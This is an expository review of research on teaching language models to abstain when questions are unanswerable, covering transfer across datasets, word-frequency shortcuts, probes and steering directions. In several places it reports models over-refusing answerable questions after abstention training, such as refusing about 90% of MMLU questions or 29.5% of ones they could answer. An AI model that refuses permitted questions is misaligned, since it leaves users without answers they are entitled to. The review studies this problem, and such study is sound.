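| Model | Training on TimeQA | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 82.7% | 54.7% |
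| 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| 7B | None | 12.6% | 91.0% |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 76.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning affected the two models in opposite ways. The 7B model had rarely abstained, and training raised its recall by 57 points but also increased its wrong abstentions from 19 to 330. The 1.5B model had abstained too readily, and training made it more selective. Zhou and colleagues describe the rise in correct abstentions as consistent for both sizes, but on SQuAD the 1.5B model made 214 fewer correct abstentions after training.

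The two models started with very different recall but ended with almost the same, so perhaps the training mainly taught them how often to abstain. The larger model was still better at choosing which questions to abstain on, since its precision was 15 points higher.

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on SQuAD. The trained model abstained on only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions. On TimeQA itself, a model trained in the same way abstained on 123 of 322. About seven in eight questions in that training had an answer, and a correct answer earned a higher reward than a correct abstention. The model's habit of answering may have carried over to SQuAD, but not whatever it had used to recognize unanswerable questions.

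### New formats

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and HellaSwag. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Each test had about 240 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Training on TimeQA | HellaSwag, recall | HellaSwag, precision | MMLU, recall | MMLU, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 15.0% | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.9% |
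| 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 17.9% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 17.4% |
| 7B | None | 2.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 13.8% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both rates for both models, so some of the learned abstention carried over. But the trained models still failed to abstain on more than four in five unanswerable questions, and most of their abstentions were on questions that had an answer. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model abstained on five unanswerable questions on HellaSwag and eight on MMLU. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalize beyond the training domain.

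### A good ranking with the wrong cut-off

On a new dataset, a model may no longer tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or it may still rank them well but abstain too often or too rarely. Luo and colleagues separated these two problems in another experiment.

Luo and colleagues trained a small network that adjusts the internal state of an otherwise unchanged Qwen 2.5 7B. The system chose between two answers and a third output, "cannot answer". They trained one version on αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two explanations is more plausible. To make unanswerable examples, they replaced both observations with unrelated text. They made unanswerable HellaSwag examples in a similar way but did not train on them.

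On HellaSwag, the version trained on αNLI abstained on 85% of the unanswerable examples. The probability it gave to "cannot answer" ranked the examples with an AUROC of 93%.

A second version, trained on MuSiQue, also ranked examples from the other datasets well but abstained too often. It declined 10% of answerable questions on MuSiQue and 27% on HellaSwag. The next table counts both correct answers and correct abstentions:

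| Method | HellaSwag | αNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MuSiQue, original cut-off | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| Trained on MuSiQue, new cut-off | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| No training, new cut-off | 78.4% | 81.5% |

Resetting the cut-off for each dataset recovered six to eight points. But the untrained model, also with new cut-offs, did at least as well when its prompt offered "cannot answer" as an option. Training on MuSiQue had improved results on that dataset but not on the other two.

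Luo and colleagues needed to know how common unanswerable questions were to set the new cut-off, though they didn't need labels. One in four test examples was unanswerable, so they set the cut-off to make the system abstain on a quarter of all test examples. Developers rarely know this proportion for real users' questions, and it may change from week to week.

More varied training data reduced the problem. When Luo and colleagues trained on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue, with the same total number of examples, the model declined to answer 10% of answerable HellaSwag questions, down from 27%. The original cut-off then worked as well as a new one, but the result was still no better than the 74.4% in the table.

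The smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B did worse. It abstained on only 8% of unanswerable HellaSwag examples after training on αNLI, and it wrongly abstained on 70% of the answerable ones after training on MuSiQue.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, had more success within mathematics. They trained a small network to predict, while a language model was still working on a problem, whether the model's final answer would be correct. A predictor trained on grade-school problems did nearly as well on competition problems as one trained on competition problems. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but both transferred predictors beat every other method in the comparison.

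The competition problems were much harder than the grade-school problems. Phi-3, one of the language models, solved 16% of the former and 87% of the latter. But both datasets require step-by-step mathematics, and the predictor could use the partial solution as well as the question. A model that has to decide before it starts answering, as with P(IK), has much less information.

### New grounds

Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest abstention varies a lot with the reason for abstaining. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. No model was best on every dataset. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general.

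Making a model larger had almost no effect on its average recall, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. More accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with deleted information, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training. Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions generally improved abstention, but not when the question lacked a necessary detail. This suggests that abstention isn't a single ability, which should mostly improve or worsen on all these kinds of questions together. However, the datasets also differ in difficulty and style, so the different reasons for abstaining don't explain all of the variation.

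These tests measured existing models, but testing whether abstention transfers between grounds for abstaining requires training on one and testing on another. Zhang and colleagues did this with R-Tuning, which trains a model to abstain on answerable questions it got wrong. They tested it on questions that contradict common sense, involve invented concepts or have no known answer. The R-Tuned models refused 87–99% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused 1–35%.

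Those tests included no answerable questions for comparison, so the high refusal rates may mean that the models recognized the new grounds for abstaining or that they refused almost everything unfamiliar. The second explanation is plausible because the rates appear to come from the R-Tuning variant that trains on stock phrases such as "It is not known", and LLaMA-7B trained with that variant also declined about 90% of ordinary MMLU questions.

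Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, started with competition mathematics problems that they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite to be unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact, making it ambiguous or adding an impossible condition. In a manual check of a sample, about 87% were unanswerable and the rest were mislabelled.

They replaced 10% of the problems in a reinforcement learning run with these versions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. These are the refusal rates after training without and with the unanswerable problems:

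| Model | New rewritten competition problems | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, came from SelfAware. Both the topic and the reason to abstain changed, from missing or contradictory information in mathematics problems to facts that nobody knows. Song, Shi and Zhao see this as generalization beyond mathematics.

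The models clearly had not learned to refuse all mathematics problems. Their accuracy fell by at most 5 points on answerable grade-school problems and by 3–10 points on a small set of harder competition problems. But Song, Shi and Zhao did not test the models on answerable factual questions. The training data contained only mathematics, so the models had practiced answering only solvable mathematics problems. A model that had learned to refuse anything else would also refuse the question about aliens.

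Three of the four models refused unanswerable factual questions more often than new examples of the kind they had trained on. The factual questions may be more obviously unanswerable, or the models may refuse anything outside mathematics. Testing the models on answerable factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The rewards could also have taught the models to abstain on problems that were too hard for them. A correct answer earned 1 point, as did refusing an unanswerable problem, and every other response earned nothing. Suppose a model judges that a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it has an answer. Refusing then earns u points on average and answering earns (1 − u) × p, so refusing pays when

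p < u / (1 − u)

If u is 10%, refusing is better whenever the model has less than an 11% chance of solving an answerable version. This might explain part of the drop on harder competition problems. Training on unanswerable questions can therefore also encourage abstention on questions whose answers the model doesn't know, even though those questions aren't labeled as unknown.

### Moving training data to another model

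A training set of unknown questions may not suit a different model, which may be able to answer some of them. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 2 abstained on more questions it could answer when they trained it on labels made for other models. Unanswerable questions avoid this problem because they leave out information that any model would need, such as the payphone price.

Li and Gu trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the payphone problem. The training helped all three, but the best amount differed by size. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.8% to 85.9% for the 8B model and by about as much for the 4B model, but only from 53.5% to 64.1% for the 1.7B model. Giving the 1.7B model the instruction in its prompt instead worked better, at 69.6%. With training, the 1.7B model's overall accuracy on the test, counting both answers and abstentions, peaked at 80.4% after four updates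 and fell to 73.1% after ten.

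## Has the model learned the wording of unanswerable questions?

After training on mathematics problems, three of Song, Shi and Zhao's four models refused 70–99% of unanswerable questions from SelfAware. The models may have detected that nobody could answer these questions. But a question like "Are we alone in the universe?" also doesn't sound much like a trivia question, and a model could learn to abstain on that style regardless of whether an answer exists.

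### Where the questions come from

To build SelfAware for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Yin, Sun and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. They took the 2,337 answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

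KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions), the dataset from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023), has the same design. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions about the future, unsolved problems, matters of opinion and similar subjects, and the researchers matched these with 3,447 answerable questions from the same three datasets that SelfAware uses.

Matching questions by meaning makes their topics more alike, but it doesn't remove differences in style. In both datasets, the source of a question reveals its label. The early outlier exposure experiments had a similar weakness, because their outliers came from different collections than the task data.

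The answerable questions in SelfAware have another problem. Yin and colleagues assumed that models would know the answers because Wikipedia contains them, but GPT-4 answered only 42.6% correctly. The scoring counts an honest "I don't know" on the rest as a mistake, so a model that abstains only when a question sounds philosophical would score higher than one that admits when it doesn't know the answer.

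Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that the SelfAware dataset doesn't measure self-knowledge. For example, it labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable, however much the model knows about mountains. Classifying such questions takes reading comprehension, which is useful but different from knowing which facts one lacks.

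Some studies use only SelfAware's unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1*, for example, follows Song, Shi and Zhao in reporting only how often a model refuses to answer them. A model could get a perfect score just by refusing any question written in their style.

### How far the words alone go

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured how well a very simple classifier could sort the questions. It uses word frequencies and ignores word order. In the usual form of this method, called TF-IDF, a word's score in a question is

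count in the question × log(number of questions / number of questions containing the word)

In a set of 600 questions, a word that appears in all of them scores zero, and a word that appears once in a question and in only five others scores log 100, or 4.6. The classifier learns a weight for each word and adds up the weighted scores. It has no knowledge of the world or information about any language model.

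This classifier reached an AUROC of 94% on both SelfAware and KUQ. When Kamiński and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still reached 89–91%. Because the same words predict the label in both datasets, success on both is weak evidence of a general ability.

This matters for a result that Amayuelas and colleagues present as generalization. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on KUQ and tested them on SelfAware, which they call out-of-domain. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common) fell from 41.9% to 23.2%. The other three fine-tuned models had rates of 26–34%. If the scores for each kind of question follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to an equal error rate of about 18%, so word frequencies alone would do better than any of the fine-tuned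 models. The comparison is rough because Kamiński and colleagues used smaller samples and only some of KUQ's categories. It doesn't prove that the Llama models relied on word cues, though such cues would have been enough to reach their error rates.

A study of robots gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach such cues. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked models questions about video recorded while moving through a building. "What is on the white cabinet?" has an answer if the video shows one white cabinet, but is ambiguous if it shows three. Annotators wrote 1,636 questions that called for abstention, and an existing dataset supplied as many answerable ones. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that accepts video, and measured how often it correctly chose between answering and abstaining:

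| System | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with the video | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with random video | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with no video | 86.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 85.9% |

The video made almost no difference, although whether many of these questions can be answered should depend on it. Wu and colleagues found that words such as "who" and "design" strongly influenced the decision. The fine-tuned model also gave the same reply to the same question about different scenes. Without the last three rows, it would have looked as if the 27-point improvement came from the model learning to recognize missing evidence.

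Surface cues also help predict which trivia questions a model will get wrong. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, using only a representation of the question from a separate encoder with 22.7 million parameters. Its AUROC was 67–83% across six datasets and was highest on ParaRel, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used to test R-Tuning.

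Part of the explanation is that a model may be good at science questions and bad at history questions, so the topic predicts the error. When Seo and colleagues gave the training and test sets different topics, the question-only encoder's AUROC on ParaRel fell from 82.6% to 57.6%, and that of a classifier using Llama's internal state fell from 88.8% to 70.3%. The internal-state classifier still did better, but its original score had greatly overstated how much it detected about individual facts. Detecting that a model is bad at history is still useful self-knowledge of a sort, but it doesn't help with topics missing from the training data.

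### Probes and minimal pairs

A language model turns a prompt into a vector at each of its layers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. Kamiński and colleagues took the vector h at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and fitted

p(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where the weights w and the constant b come from labeled examples. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains information that separates the two kinds. The model may or may not use this information when it replies.

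Hidden states also contain information about wording, so a successful probe on SelfAware proves little. Minimal pairs are a better test, and Kamiński and colleagues used two sets of them. The first, SUM, pairs Song, Shi and Zhao's rewritten competition problems with the originals. The second, based on MuSiQue, presents each question twice, once with the passages needed to answer it and once with a crucial paragraph replaced by a similar one that doesn't contain the answer.

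The word-frequency classifier scored 24% on SUM and 48% on MuSiQue. The SUM score is far below chance, probably because one half of a pair could be in the training data and the other in the test data. The classifier would then learn that certain words mean "answerable" and be tested on almost the same words with the opposite label. Probes averaged AUROCs of 94–98% across the datasets, and they beat the word classifier by 44–72 points on the mathematics and passage datasets. When Kamiński and colleagues shuffled the training labels, the probes fell to 47–52%, so their success did not come from the fitting procedure alone.

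They then applied each probe, without any adjustment, to other datasets. The six datasets covered three reasons a question can be unanswerable, with two datasets for each: information missing from a mathematics problem, information missing from a passage, and facts that nobody knows. The probes transferred well between the two mathematics datasets (AUROC 77–97%) and between the two passage datasets (77–90%), in both directions and in all six models. This consistency is encouraging, because *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that earlier detectors often failed on new datasets. Since these tests included SUM and MuSiQue, the results are also good evidence that memorized wording is not the whole explanation.

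### Different grounds

Transfer between grounds was much less consistent. Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, AUROC ranged from 38% to 94% depending on the model and direction, at the layer that worked best on all six datasets. Between mathematics and MuSiQue, it ranged from 17% to 90%. An AUROC of 17% means the probe mostly ranked the questions backwards.

Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 46–57% on SUM. This could mean that models represent "nobody knows this" separately from "a number is missing". But the probe might also have learned the style of SelfAware's questions, which would be useless on mathematics problems. To find out, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the question's word frequencies, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what remained. These are the AUROC figures for moving from SelfAware to SUM:

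| Model | Original hidden states | Word information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 55% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52% | 79% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 57% | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 46% | 53% |

Transfer improved in every model, and by more than 20 points in three of them. In those three, wording had apparently hidden a signal that the two grounds share. The probes still had AUROCs of 81–92% within SelfAware, so the hidden states contained more than word frequencies.

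If models did represent unknowable facts separately, the adjusted SelfAware probes should transfer better to KUQ than to mathematics. They did in four of the six models, but in three of those the advantage was only about two points. In the fourth, Granite, the probes scored 78% on KUQ and 53% on mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the question is unresolved, which seems right. Word frequencies don't capture everything about style, so subtracting them can't fully correct for how SelfAware and KUQ were built. A better test would pair questions about unknowable facts with closely matched answerable versions.

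Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used matched questions to study two related reasons to abstain, ambiguity and missing knowledge. For ambiguity, they paired a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out with the same question without the year. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel or person with an invented one. For each reason, they averaged the difference in hidden states over 64 pairs to get a direction. Qwen3-4B abstained more when they added a direction to the hidden states in its middle layers, and less when they subtracted it. Unlike a probe, this shows that changing the hidden state changes the reply.

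Directions from matched pairs had a larger effect than directions from separately collected questions, as one would expect if the separately collected questions partly captured differences between sources. But Itai and colleagues tested both on matched pairs, which favors the directions from matched pairs. The directions for ambiguity and invented names also overlapped a little. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on invented names too, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.16, where 1 would mean they were identical. The cosine between two random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions would typically differ from zero by only about 0.02.

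Signals can also fail to carry over when the format changes, even if the reason for unanswerability stays the same. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time, and used probes trained on single questions to detect when the model had enough information. In three of four models, AUROC was only 20–55% in the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 93%, but much of that came from the position of the turn, since later turns are more likely to be answerable. Among turns at the same position, these probes averaged 79–81% and the word-frequency classifier 79%.

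A probe that ranks questions well also needs a suitable threshold. Kamiński and colleagues built a system that abstained whenever a probe gave a question more than a 50% chance of being unanswerable. The probe had been trained only on other grounds for unanswerability. The share of correct replies rose from 32–43% to 52–61%, but telling the model to abstain when necessary gave 58–66%. In the two models they analyzed further, the system abstained on 94–99% of mathematics problems and on no SQuAD questions, although its rankings within each dataset were mostly better than chance.

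### When the instruction disappears

Wording elsewhere in the prompt can also control abstention. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half of its training prompts including an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, it never abstained on unanswerable questions, so its accuracy on them was zero.

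In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, similar training had raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions from 53.9% to over 93%, and on SUM from 5.5% to over 74%. They conclude that the model had not learned abstention as a general skill, and recommend including the instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

They don't name the model or the test set used in the removal experiment. One possible explanation for the result is that the model never abstained on training prompts that lacked the instruction, so reinforcement learning had no abstentions to reward on those prompts. The result also doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize unanswerable questions, since it may have recognized them but learned to abstain only when told to.

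Other methods don't need an instruction. Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA models learned to abstain when given only the question, as did the Llama models fine-tuned on KUQ. Li and Gu's training aims to make the instruction unnecessary by moving the model toward what it would have written with the instruction. After training on the payphone problem, Qwen3-4B abstained more often without the instruction than the original model did with it.

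Given their other experiments, memorized wording is unlikely to explain that gain. The gain disappeared when they restored the missing price. The short training questions without numbers also worked, though they shared no five-word sequence with any test question. Even a request to answer "a general question", with no question supplied, raised abstention on unanswerable test questions from 47.0% to 76.2%. A similar short prompt about a policy, with all the necessary information included, raised it only to 49.8%.

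Li and Gu also fitted probes to the original model and applied them to the trained model. The average AUROC was 95.7% before training and 95.5% after, and the probes performed equally well on minimal pairs. This fits the reasoning traces, in which the model often identified the gap even before training.

### Four tests for a learned pattern

These studies suggest four tests for whether a model has learned a boundary or only a pattern: a word-frequency baseline, minimal pairs, a ground left out of training, and a comparison model trained with randomly placed "I don't know" labels. Kamiński and colleagues ran versions of the first three, but on probes rather than on a model trained to abstain. Kang and colleagues ran the fourth on trivia questions.

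An invented example shows how the tests work together. The first two questions form a minimal pair, and the last two reverse it:

| Invented question | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A pump drains a full 240-liter tank at 8 liters a minute. How many minutes does it take? | 30 |
| A pump drains a full 240-liter tank at 8 liters a stroke. How many minutes does it take? | Abstain |
| A pump drains a full 240-liter tank at 8 liters a stroke. How many strokes does it take? | 30 |
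| A pump drains a full 240-liter tank at 8 liters a minute. How many strokes does it take? | Abstain |

With only the first pair, "stroke" would identify the unanswerable question. If many pairs in a dataset used the same kind of edit, a word-frequency classifier would score well, which would reveal the problem. Adding the reversed pair fixes this because every word then appears equally often in answerable and unanswerable questions. To get all four questions right, a model has to compare the unit in the rate with the unit in the question.

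On a minimal pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the model should get credit only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. A model that always abstains gets half of the individual questions right but no complete pairs. A model that abstains at random 60% of the time, and otherwise answers the first question correctly, would get 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of the pairs right.

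The training data could cover false premises and facts that nobody knows, but include no problems with missing information. If the model then abstained on the second pump question and answered the first, that would suggest it had learned something broader than the grounds in its training data. If it abstained on both, it might just be refusing an unfamiliar kind of problem. Song, Shi and Zhao's test on SelfAware did not rule this out.

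**Random labels.** This test trains a comparison model with the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned to its training questions at random. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way abstained at a steady rate regardless of how familiar the questions were. If the comparison model abstains more often on the second pump question than on the first, it could probably already tell them apart, so the distinction shouldn't be attributed to the choice of labels. The test can't identify which feature the properly trained model uses, so the other three tests are still needed.

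All four tests should also be run without an instruction to abstain, because Wang and colleagues' model would have looked much more capable than it was if it had been tested only with one.

Unknown questions need a different kind of pair, because they have no missing detail to restore. One option is to train two models, each on labels made for it, and then give both the same question when only one knows the answer. If each model abstains only when it doesn't know the answer, the question's wording alone can't explain the difference. The models might still have learned different rules about topics, with one abstaining on history and the other on science, so the test questions should come from topics that neither model encountered during this training.

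## Which signals inside the model abstention can use

Tuning a model to say "I don't know" can generalize to new questions only if the model's hidden states differ between questions it would answer correctly and questions it would get wrong. Researchers have found internal signals for whether a model recognizes a name and for whether a passage contains an answer. Both help a model decide when to abstain, but it can recognize the name in a question and still get the answer wrong.

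### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that Google's Gemma 2 models recognize a basketball player, film, song or city. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

A hidden state mixes information about many things, so they took it apart with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that approximates the hidden state h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

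h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Training favors accurate approximations in which most of the amounts aᵢ are zero. Each direction, or feature, then often corresponds to something a person can name. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 85 points for players. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of entity, which ruled out features that worked only for players or only for songs.

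The best features came from the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of the small Gemma 2 chat model, the model refused almost every question about unknown entities and one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these directions may ordinarily have less effect than they did in the experiment.

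The features came from the base model, before chat fine-tuning, yet they changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. If so, "I don't know" tuning only has to connect a familiarity signal the model already learned in pretraining to a new reply.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, seems to decline questions by default, because features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active in its conversations with users unless features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologizes. When the question is about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". Artificially activating the familiar-name features in the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport.

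This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image classification paper he didn't write, apparently recognizing his name without being able to recall a paper by him. Several familiar-name features were weakly active, and reducing their activity enough made the model refuse.

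A signal can also separate known from unknown names without causing abstention. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. Its direct effect on the output was to make words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", a typical opening for a made-up answer, more likely. For a question about the capital of "Norlandia", the layer under study mostly favored "Nor", the start of the invented name.

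### Knowing the subject but not the fact

For a question about a famous person, the model needs a signal about the particular fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a measure of how widely activity is spread within the hidden states of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The measure could reveal that a model had never encountered the made-up athlete "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether it was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

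Ferrando and colleagues had somewhat more success with a feature in a Gemma chat model. Among the questions the model answered rather than declined, their best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%. The same feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. But their questions covered both obscure and well-known entities, so some of that separation may come only from how familiar the model is with each entity.

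*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error that such tests usually mix. An unassociated error has little to do with the subject of the question. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", much as it would for anyone else. An associated error comes from a strong but misleading connection. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in text, so a model might write that Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu.

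The same association can also produce true statements about Obama, so the errors it causes are hard to detect. The paper gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a true statement, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.

To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. Attention is the step by which a transformer passes information from one word to another, so blocking it stops the later words from drawing on what the model has retrieved about the subject. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original predictions P and the new ones Q:

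JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% before the block and 10% after it, with everything else treated as one alternative. The divergence is 0.37. If "Portland" falls only from 20% to 15%, the divergence is about 0.002. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This threshold is demanding because some correct answers must fall below it, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors moderately connected to the subject.

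The 12,293 prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B got 3,506 of them right, and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors were therefore only 16% of all errors, but they were much more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
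|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

For the most viewed subjects, 29% of the errors were associated. If users mostly ask about well-known people, they will see this kind of error more often than the overall figure suggests.

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the representation of the subject's name changed the predictions strongly for both, but much less for unassociated errors. The corruption test is a useful check because, unlike the attention test, it wasn't used to sort the errors. In a late layer, the hidden states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.5. The average was about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, presumably because each of those hidden states contained information about a different person.

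Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3 8B, along with three scores that don't use hidden states:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 91% | 65% |
| Attention to the subject's name | 92% | 58% |
| Hidden state at the last token | 93% | 69% |
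| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% |
| Page views of the subject | 87% | 48% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 84% | 62% |

Page views alone, which contain no information about the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did, so these errors are a weak test of self-knowledge. For associated errors, the probability of the answer was useless, because the model was about as confident when an association led it to a wrong answer as when it was right. The best probe reached 69%, so the hidden states contained some information about these errors, but far too little for reliable abstention. Sorting training questions by entropy, as one version of R-Tuning does, would probably mislabel many of the questions that produce associated errors as "sure".

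### Refusal tuning on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues next tested whether fine-tuning could teach Llama 3 8B to refuse these questions. One training set paired 1,000 questions that led to unassociated errors with refusals in ten different wordings. The other did the same with 1,000 questions that led to associated errors. Both sets also included 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with those answers as targets. Each model trained for one pass through its data, and each test used 200 new questions of each kind:

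| Errors in the training set | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

After training on unassociated errors, the model also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It refused associated errors at about the same rate (28%), so whatever cue it had learned for refusing did not distinguish them from correct answers.

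Training directly on associated errors didn't solve the problem. The model refused only a third of new ones, even though half its training examples were refusals of this kind. Longer training might help, since the model made only one pass through 2,000 examples. But the probes fitted to the same distinction also did poorly, so too little training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

For a rough calculation, suppose 100 questions concern the most viewed subjects and the refusal rates after training on unassociated errors apply to them. Before training, the model gives 52 correct answers, 14 associated errors and 34 unassociated ones. Afterwards it gives about 37 correct answers, 10 associated errors and 6 unassociated ones. The share of its answers that are wrong falls from 48% to about 31%, but the model also refuses about 15 questions it previously answered correctly. About 10 of the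 16 remaining errors are associated, so most of the errors users still receive produce internal signals similar to those of correct answers.

Most "I don't know" training sets probably resemble the one with unassociated errors. Five in six of Llama 3 8B's errors were unassociated. If a developer collects the questions a model gets wrong and finds the same proportion, fine-tuning can lower its loss mainly by linking refusal to weak recall. This fits the blind-guess account, in which a fine-tuned model falls back on a learned reply when a question is unfamiliar. Weak recall depends on the model and carries over to new names, so it is a better basis for abstaining than the wording of the question, although it isn't a signal that an answer is false.

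All of this evidence comes from small models and short factual prompts. Cheang and colleagues found similar patterns in Mistral 7B, where the best detector reached 92% on unassociated errors and 63% on associated ones. They didn't test larger models, long answers or models that reason before answering, and they didn't ask the models to state their confidence. A model that writes out several steps might recall that Obama was born in Hawaii and correct itself, and a probe at the end of a short prompt would not detect this.

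### Signals that information is missing

Questions about a passage are different because the model can compare the question with the passage. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, by Lavi, Milo and Geva, looks for a single direction in the model's hidden states that represents unanswerability. They used Llama 3 8B and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, with four datasets of questions about passages. Like Itai and colleagues, they computed directions from average differences in hidden states, with one candidate for each layer at each of several positions at the end of the prompt. They chose the candidate that, when added to the hidden state, most increased the probability that the model would begin the word "unanswerable". A new question's score is how far its hidden state extends along that direction. Unlike the direction in an ordinary probe,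 the chosen direction has to affect the reply as well as separate the examples.

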